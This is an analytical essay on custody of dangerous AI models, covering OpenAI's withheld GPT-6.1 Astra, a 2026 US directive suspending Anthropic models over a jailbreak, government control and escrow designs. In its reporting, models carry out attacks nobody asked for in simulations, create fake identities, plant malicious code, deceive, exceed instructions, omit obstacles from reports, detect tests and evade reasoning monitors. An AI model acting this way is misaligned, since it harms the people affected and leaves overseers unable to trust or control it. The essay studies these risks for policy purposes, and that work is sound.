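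OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but kept the weights and limited the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group. It tightened these rules in November when it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), which says OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer cyber refusals only to a smaller group with separate approval. OpenAI still monitors those users and limits the riskiest kinds of help.

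Restrictions on users don't address what the model might do on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers and slipped harmful code into open-source projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, and the institute ran it without OpenAI's cyber filters, so the result is weak evidence of how often customers would see this. Still, a trustworthy customer could have given Astra the task that led to such an attack.

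OpenAI did not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a model that was supposed to be much better at working without human help. But the model did poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Together, these tendencies are especially bad in a model designed to work unsupervised.

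After cancelling Astra 6.1, OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. A base model is the product of an early, large stage of training, and later training shapes how it behaves. Reusing it makes sense if the problem came from the later training, but if the base model contributed, the next version could inherit the same tendencies.

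OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than two months after it canceled GPT-6.1. The new model may come from the same base model as 6.1, given the plan that Jackson describes. OpenAI has not announced a return for 6.1. On November 18, it gave 6.1 as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. That description allows for a later release, though most press reports had called the model canceled or scrapped.

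Outsiders can't easily see where OpenAI drew the line between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI faulted GPT-6.1 for failing to stay within its authority and for how it told users about its work. Yet the system card that Mowshowitz quotes shows that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. GPT-6.2 was therefore worse than the model already on sale on one of the problems that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse still, but this comparison doesn't show whether it was.

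### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes how a model now moves toward release. It passes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and needs a safety review before each new stage. Reviewers consider whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach.

The protections change as a model moves from research to deployment. During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so staff train and test it in sealed environments with no live internet connection. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work and can give it much more access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, mentions the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. At this stage, the company depends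 more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. During external deployment, customers can use the model too.

OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop a model, a system called "Control Room" that can cut off further output from a research task within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the system that serves the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch. A broader shutdown takes longer to reverse. After a model in training got limited internet access in September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

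These reviews give OpenAI several chances to stop a model instead of a single one just before release. The company writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the advisory group recommend safeguards and the company's leadership approve or reject them. Executives responsible for OpenAI's revenue can therefore overrule its safety advisers, subject to oversight by the board committee.

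OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any major training run of this kind continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases, and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

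One difficulty is that models can recognize tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a model may change its behavior to match what it thinks the tester wants. This can make the model look better or worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reason about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. These findings suggest that the tests are useful for comparing models, but much less useful for estimating how often a given model will misbehave.

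Monitoring may be getting harder too. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors can still catch particular escape attempts when they have access to both the model's reasoning and its actions. If he is right, the developer will gradually lose one of its main advantages as a custodian.

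### Use inside the company

A model that the public can't use may still be running inside the company. OpenAI's stages explicitly allow a model that never reaches customers to remain in internal deployment.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, described the problem well before these cases. It argued that a model in internal use could sabotage research, copy its weights out of the company, or win human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Tests just before release come too late to catch any of this. METR compared AI developers with researchers who handle dangerous pathogens and must take strong precautions long before there is a product.

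Internal use can be more hazardous than public use in some respects. Staff may work with versions that lack the public safeguards, and those versions may have access to the company's own code. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal code with AI grew a hundredfold in six months. A model with such access could quietly distort the experiments its developer uses to make safety decisions, for example by hiding an inconvenient result. There is little evidence that this has happened on a serious scale, but it would also be hard to notice.

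Developers have good reason to keep using a withheld model, because researchers need to run it to find out why it misbehaved. OpenAI put that research ahead of other uses when it let safety work on Astra resume first. But a company may also describe a model as withheld while its engineers use it to build the next one. Restricted research and ordinary internal use should have different names because their risks are very different.

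The law does little to separate them. According to Transformer, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A single state adviser reviews the assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices described in them. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, without judging the quality of the plan.

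### Whether a company can judge its own model

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A company earns more when it has the best model on the market. The news of the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI was still under commercial pressure when it released GPT-6.2, because it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from its stock market debut.

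Jackson also doubts that OpenAI promptly discloses problems. He writes that the company apparently took weeks to tell officials that its agents had got into Australian government medical data. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit presents only one side, but if even part of this is accurate, outsiders have been judging OpenAI's custody on incomplete information.

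A company can also change the rules it sets for itself, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to delete models it couldn't secure. Lifting a restriction on a model is even easier, because the company may only need to decide internally that the new safeguards are good enough. It may be right, but it also profits from reaching that conclusion.

The developers' best reply is that they have made sacrifices for safety. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and cancelled a major release. Jackson gives the company credit for this and notes that investors seem to dislike talk of safety problems, which makes it less likely that the cancellation was a publicity stunt. These decisions are evidence of good faith, but OpenAI made most of them under intense public attention after the Hugging Face break-in, so they are weaker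 evidence of what it would do with less public attention and a competitor ahead. They also provide no evidence about the other developers, some of which are further behind.

Developers also point to outside scrutiny. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations whose staff will examine its models from inside the company. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

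The terms give these assessors some independence. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account, in which a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

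The assessors will see much less than an employee would, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's Slack. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

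Better access would make the assessors' reports more reliable, and a critical report could embarrass OpenAI into keeping a model restricted. But the assessors' job is to investigate and publish, so OpenAI can still release a model over their objections.

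## Putting the model under government control

Unlike OpenAI's outside assessors, a government can order a company to stop offering a model and punish it if it refuses. The mildest form of control is an order restricting who may use the model while the developer keeps the weights. A government can also obtain its own copy of the weights, or take sole possession of them so that the developer can no longer run the model.

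The only form of control that governments have clearly used on a model they considered dangerous is the mildest, and the main case is the US directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Government facilities have received copies of models for other reasons. For example, OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but this made the laboratory a customer with an unusually secure installation. No government is publicly known to have taken sole possession of an advanced model.

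### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

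Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone that night. Customers don't normally prove their citizenship to use a chatbot, and many reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that the ban could affect a sales platform or coding tool that passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5. Given more time, Anthropic might have kept serving customers whose staff it could verify, but a total shutdown was the safer choice with 90 minutes to act and the threat of criminal penalties.

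In law, the directive restricted who could use the two models, although customers experienced it as a suspension. It left the weights with Anthropic, whose American staff could still legally run both models.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The Commerce Department had earlier used one to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule, and doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that no interagency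 review had taken place, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, whereas his order covered almost all foreign nationals. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

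Both require an export. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country only if someone "releases" it to them. A Fable user gets answers but never sees the weights. The department has traditionally classed cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

The department's best reply is that distillation requires only a model's answers, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. But programmers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with effort, from the version that computers run, and the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein offers another theory, that an answer containing information needed for a cyberattack is itself controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers,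 but blocking the whole model would be justified only if Anthropic's filters couldn't catch them.

Export law fits the weights much better, because anyone who has them has the technology. An order to keep a dangerous model's files away from foreigners would have a stronger legal basis than the June directive. But the government still wouldn't have the files, because export controls govern who may receive an item and include no general power to take it from its owner.

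### The disputed jailbreak

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in any detail. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused.

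Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the company, the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It accepted that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, but warned that a general rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases.

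Anthropic's first statement probably understated the problem. According to Spencer Fane, Amazon's researchers had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaws, which is closer to an attack than finding them is. But Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could do the same. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 alone did little to protect anyone.

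Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban, saying it took the best models away from defenders. Some worked for companies that wanted the models back, but defenders are still worse off when they suddenly lose a model built to find software flaws.

The government's assessment is hard to judge from outside. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and that such evaluations are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. The Miami Herald carried aReport in which a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Officials may have had good reason to change their minds within days, but nobody can check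 that without seeing the evidence.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, after Lutnick allowed Anthropic on June 26 to offer it to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The license requirement no longer applied to organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

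Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had more safeguards. That makes sense if the government trusted the listed users more than the safeguards. Semafor reports that the US government had also worried that one partner using Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, had close links to China.

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic admitted the classifier might block harmless requests more often.

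Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, the company also promised the government early access to future models, rapid sharing of information about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. These conditions went far beyond repairing one flaw, as the government had used its control over two existing models to gain influence over models Anthropic hadn't built yet.

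Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for jailbreaks. Its four measures are how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). The scale may be the most useful result of the episode, because the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding was serious.

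The directive took effect within hours because Anthropic cooperated and ran the models on servers it could control. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The objection is strong for files that anyone can copy, but a hosted model has a chokepoint. Restoring the models took much longer, partly because Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Letting known organizations use Mythos 5 first was a sensible way to restore some of its benefits early, but the officials who had imposed the ban also chose the organizations. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement, and Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal.

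### The secret US review framework

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of advanced models before their release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days. Officials were to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would have the final say on which models the framework covers. The order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licensing system.

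According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the White House finalized the framework in August and was still keeping it secret in mid-October. Outsiders don't know exactly which models it covers or whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. Most of what they do know comes from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the government will review closed models in secure environments while limiting their use by the developer's employees for 30 days.

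If that report is accurate, the review would reduce risks from internal use, which tests just before release usually miss. It might also give the government a copy of the weights for a month, depending on who runs the secure environments. The executive order left the safeguards for weights to be decided later.

The same report says that open models are exempt. For custody this is backwards, because nobody can withdraw an open model after release. The secrecy also favors large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the rules.

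The framework may be less voluntary in practice than its name suggests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June to a small group of partners at the government's request, and reportedly got approval for a wide release in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. That seems a fair description of the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, though a company willing to risk a conflict with the government could still challenge its authority.

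### The European Commission's powers

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Elsewhere, the Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its supply to the market, and recalling it as getting it back from the businesses that use it or disabling it there.

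The Commission can first evaluate the model, and may demand access to it, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to fix a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. The Act calls the Commission's demands "requests", but a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

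The provider also gets protections that Anthropic didn't have in June. The Commission must state its reasons and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can act first in urgent cases. The test for withdrawal is still vague. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but it can order a withdrawal wherever that is "necessary and appropriate".

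These enforcement powers began to apply only on August 2, 2026, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but Article 93 doesn't let it take the weights or stop an American company from using the model in the United States. The US government has more power over European access than the EU does, because most of the leading developers are American. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated in June to find that they depended on US decisions.

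### A bill that would give the government the weights

The clearest US proposal for handing over weights is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, provide materials that could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

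The duty would apply from the start of a training run, so the department could ask for weights long before a release. It could also test a model in classified conditions and recommend ways to contain it. But developers would only have to cooperate with the tests, not pass them. The bill would give the department no explicit power to stop a model's release, even if a test showed that the model was dangerous.

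The bill has no rules on how the department should guard the weights, how long it could keep them, or when it must return or delete them. These omissions matter because the developer would keep its own copy, so a government copy would give thieves another target. The bill also requires the department to prepare options for managing superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape their control. These options include a stronger form of government control, "potential nationalization".

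The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, supports the bill as a domestic foundation for governing advanced AI. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills on government power over advanced models, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

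Sole government possession of a model would almost certainly need a new law. In 1952 the US Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Even if Congress passed such a law, the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes, and a leading model could be worth far more than it cost to develop.

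### The case for a government custodian

The best argument for state custody is that a government can impose the same legal restrictions on every developer at once and prosecute anyone who evades them. This would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. Even while objecting to the June directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

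Governments also have experience keeping secrets from other governments, which Anthropic's ASL-3 security was not meant to do. A national laboratory already has isolated networks, armed guards and vetted staff. These precautions don't guarantee security, since government agencies have had serious leaks too, but few companies could maintain similar ones for a disk that needs to stay offline for decades.

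Another argument for government control is accountability. If a stolen model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims will be people who never used it or invested in its developer. Voters can replace a government that takes foolish risks with their safety, whereas a company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders. The United States applied similar reasoning to nuclear material. A 1946 law gave the government ownership of the material that can fuel a bomb, and Congress didn't allow private ownership until 1964. The comparison has limits because models, unlike uranium, can be copied, but it shows that a democracy can keep a dangerous product of private industry under public ownership for years.

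### Objections to state control

Voters and courts can hold the government accountable only if they can see what it is doing, and in 2026 they mostly couldn't. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the executive can pull a model off the market without meeting set criteria or publishing its reasons, and that companies cannot appeal. It is especially concerned that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, imagines an administration secretly giving one party early access to a powerful model before an election.

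Cato slightly overstates the lack of recourse. On June 23, a customer, Legion Legaltech, sued over the directive. But the export control statute exempts such decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies, which leaves challengers with narrower arguments that are harder to win.

Supporters of state control can reply that these are faults of the current system, which a better law could correct. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the president may need power to restrict models temporarily, provided there is mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That reply is a good one for an order restricting users, because a court can lift the order and restore access. It is weaker once the government has a copy of the weights, because a judge can order officials to return the files, but the developer would struggle to prove that they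 had kept nothing.

Ball makes an economic case against nationalizing the companies. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at leading developers, and a secretive government project might not be able to employ them. Taxpayers would also have to fund the data centers, on which private investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. He also opposes licensing because no single agency could judge every risk of such a general technology, and both the industry and its opponents would pressure the agency. He wants companies to disclose more about the most serious risks, government specialists to test for threats to national security, and private organizations to verify the companies' safety claims.

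These arguments are strong against the government running the whole industry but much weaker against it storing a single withdrawn model, which requires neither thousands of researchers nor a new data center. Even limited control can affect foreign staff, though. The June directive barred some of Anthropic's employees from the models they might have needed to fix. Investors might also put less money into advanced models if the government could seize the most capable ones, which is another reason to pay compensation and define the grounds for seizure narrowly.

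The most serious objection to state possession is that a government may want to use the model. A model that is too good at hacking for public release is valuable to an army or intelligence service for that same reason. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. If the government had held the weights, Anthropic's refusal would have had much less force.

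Congress could give the weights to a civilian agency and forbid anyone to run them. The Department of Energy, the agency named in the Senate bill, is formally civilian but also builds the country's nuclear weapons. Compliance with the ban would also be hard to verify, because the secrecy that protects the weights from foreign spies would hide any misuse from the public. A legislature worried about such misuse would have reason to prefer a custodian with no military use for the model.

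## Depositing the model with an escrow agent

For decades, software companies have deposited their code with escrow agents, which release it only under conditions agreed in advance. Escrow is appealing for a dangerous AI model because the agent would have no products to sell or military to equip. But standard escrow contracts are designed to give customers access to software, so they would need extensive changes to keep a model out of use.

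### Ordinary software escrow

A business that licenses software usually gets only the version that computers run. The supplier keeps the source code, the human-readable text that programmers need to repair or change the program. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the customer may have a program that nobody can fix. Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits the source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier fails. According to a guide to UK practice by the law firm Pinsent Masons, suppliers rarely like escrow and are more likely to agree to it when they have built the software for one customer or expect substantial fees.

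Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020) is a contract between a supplier, a customer and an escrow agent for software that customers use online. The supplier has 20 business days to upload the code and must send another copy after each new release. It also hands over passwords and encryption keys, a description of the hardware and software needed to rebuild the product, and contact details for the people who understand it.

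An incomplete deposit is useless, so customers can pay to have deposits tested. The simplest tests check that the files open and contain no viruses. In the most thorough, someone builds the program from the deposited code and checks that it works. *Source code escrow*, guidance from Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), recommends the most thorough kind. Escrow London doesn't guarantee that a deposit will be usable even if it passes the company's tests.

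The customer can claim the code if the supplier becomes insolvent, closes down, or fails to fix a serious lapse in support within 10 business days of a warning. The customer sends the agent a formal declaration, which the agent forwards to the supplier. If the supplier doesn't object within 10 business days, the agent releases the code within the next 10. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code until both sides agree or an arbitrator decides, from written documents alone, whether the release condition had occurred.

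Software escrow is fairly cheap. EscrowTech's *Software Escrow Costs and Technology Escrow Fees* lists a $995 setup fee for some services and $250 for each release. The customer commonly pays. VITA considers this a possible advantage because a bankrupt supplier may stop paying the agent just when the customer needs the code.

Some firms now sell "AI escrow" on similar terms. Escode's *What is software escrow* describes a version that covers a model's weights and the settings needed to rebuild the system. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* starts at $599 a month and includes daily copying and release at any hour. Both products protect customers against a supplier's failure. Codekeeper tells customers that they can't deposit the weights of a model they use through another company's service, so a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't put that company's main models in escrow.

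### Why a dangerous model needs the reverse

In ordinary escrow, the supplier keeps its own copy and continues selling the product, while the deposited copy protects someone else's access to it. An extra copy of a dangerous model would only give thieves another place to steal it from, so the developer would have to surrender or disable every copy it has. This arrangement, which can be called hazard escrow, removes the supplier's own access to the model.

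The defaults have to change as well. Under Escrow London's template, a supplier that ignores a customer's claim for 10 business days loses its right to block the release. In hazard escrow, the agent should keep the model if a release request goes unanswered. Speed also matters much less. A business whose software has failed may need the code immediately, but nobody needs a withdrawn model back that quickly, and a slow process gives the agent time to discover that a request is fraudulent.

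In ordinary escrow, the customer has a strong interest in making it work, and can order tests and complain when the supplier misses an update. Hazard escrow protects the general public, who aren't party to the agreement and can't inspect the deposit. Somebody has to take the customer's place, probably a regulator or an independent panel with a contractual right to inspect the deposit and sue if either side breaks the agreement.

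Developers would have less reason than ordinary suppliers to agree to escrow, because surrendering a model would immediately cut off its revenue and research value, whereas an ordinary supplier gives up nothing unless it fails. A developer might still agree under legal pressure, or because it couldn't protect the weights itself. In the second case, escrow would be an alternative to deletion, which Anthropic's 2024 policy required when the company could not secure a dangerous model.

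*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips would encrypt the weights during training. The developer could train and test the model, but only chips authorized or held by an oversight body could decrypt it for deployment. This would avoid much of the problem of surrendering copies, because the developer would have no readable copy to hide. But the developer would need suitable chips and would have to accept the lock before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous.

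### What the developer would hand over

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it has released can help design pathogens. The developer stops serving the model and agrees to put it in hazard escrow.

The deposit should include the final weights, late checkpoints, and any derivatives that keep the dangerous ability, especially versions without the public model's safeguards. It should also include the software that runs the model and the usage logs, because researchers may need both to work out what went wrong. The logs could contain customers' private data and the model's dangerous answers, so they need nearly as much protection as the weights.

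An ordinary escrow agent wants everything in one package so that the customer can get started quickly. With a dangerous model, a thief who took the package could get started quickly too. The agent should therefore receive the weights encrypted, while someone else keeps the key, possibly split among several holders through secret sharing. Storing the software that runs the model separately would help a little, though a skilled thief could probably write a replacement.

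Delivery also needs more care. Escrow London accepts deposits over the internet and disclaims responsibility for intrusions during the transfer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting models from the most capable state attackers, requires weights to stay in enclaves with no direct network connection between sites. Large transfers must travel on encrypted physical media under guard or similar protection. A two-terabyte model could be delivered on a single drive in one well-planned trip.

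The agent then has to check that it has received the real model. NVIDIA describes a signing method in which the developer lists a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, for every file in a model and signs the list. A valid signature proves only that the deposit is what the developer signed, and a dishonest developer could sign and deposit worthless files. The check is much stronger if the developer registered the fingerprints when it first released the model, before it had any reason to cheat.

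If there is no earlier fingerprint, the agent has to run the model. Testers could give it prompts that customers once sent and compare its answers with the records, preferably records that the developer didn't supply. The answers may not match exactly, because the original service may have added randomness and different chips can produce slightly different results. Testers would do this once, in a sealed room, before locking the weights away. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the developer had kept no other copy.

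### Ownership, access and return

Under Escrow London's template, the supplier remains the sole owner of the deposit. Developers would also want to keep ownership under a hazard agreement, but an owner could sell the weights, offer them as security for a loan, or go to court to get them back. If ownership passed to the agent, the agent might sell them. A trust would probably work better, because the trustee would legally own the weights but could use them only for the purposes in the trust's founding document.

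The agreement should set different rules for research, return and deletion. Research is the easiest to allow, since visiting scientists can work at the agent's site without taking a copy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a similar arrangement tried by Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, which builds software for sharing data privately. They placed an Anthropic model and the institute's biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment. Anthropic couldn't see the questions, the institute couldn't see the weights, and each could refuse any computation. After setup, the test took less than two hours. The method had not yet been scaled up to the largest models, and Anthropic kept its model throughout, so the trial supports supervised testing but didn't test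 escrow itself.

Research use might require only the independent panel's approval and notice to the developer. Returning the model to the developer should also require evidence that the original danger no longer exists or that new safeguards control it. Deletion needs the panel's approval too, even though it reduces risk, because a developer facing a lawsuit might want to destroy evidence. The agent could be allowed to delete the weights on its own in an emergency, such as an attack it couldn't stop.

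When the parties to an ordinary escrow agreement disagree, Escrow London keeps the deposit until they settle the dispute, and this rule works well for dangerous models too. But its arbitrator only has to decide questions such as whether a supplier is insolvent, and written documents may well be enough for that. Documents won't establish whether a model is safe to run, so a workable release condition would refer to something the agent can confirm, for example that a named institute has repeated a particular test and the model has passed.

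The agent would also have to check requests more carefully. Escrow London may rely on any document it reasonably believes to be genuine and has no duty to check the facts in it. A hazard agent would receive only a few requests a year, so it could require every official who approves one to appear in person.

### Bankruptcy, takeovers and court orders

Bankruptcy is the main reason for ordinary escrow, but it is also one of the main threats to hazard escrow. VITA points out that US bankruptcy law lets a customer enforce an escrow agreement that accompanies a software license. A hazard agreement wouldn't accompany a license, so it might not have this protection. The trustee who runs a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and the weights could be among its most valuable assets. Putting the weights in a trust well before the company gets into financial trouble would help, though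 creditors can challenge recent transfers made for too little in return.

Under Escrow London's template, the customer can claim the code if the supplier sells its rights to a company that doesn't offer similar protection within 60 days. In a hazard agreement, a sale must never trigger a release. The new owner should inherit all the restrictions, and any request for the model's return should wait until the regulator has examined the buyer. The clause must also apply when someone buys the whole company, because the company that signed the contract would still exist under new control.

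Court orders are harder to handle by contract. If someone sues Escrow London or threatens to, it may hand the deposit to the clerk of a court and let the parties argue over it there. A courthouse would be a very unsafe place to keep a model that can help design a pathogen, though the arrangement is sensible for payroll software.

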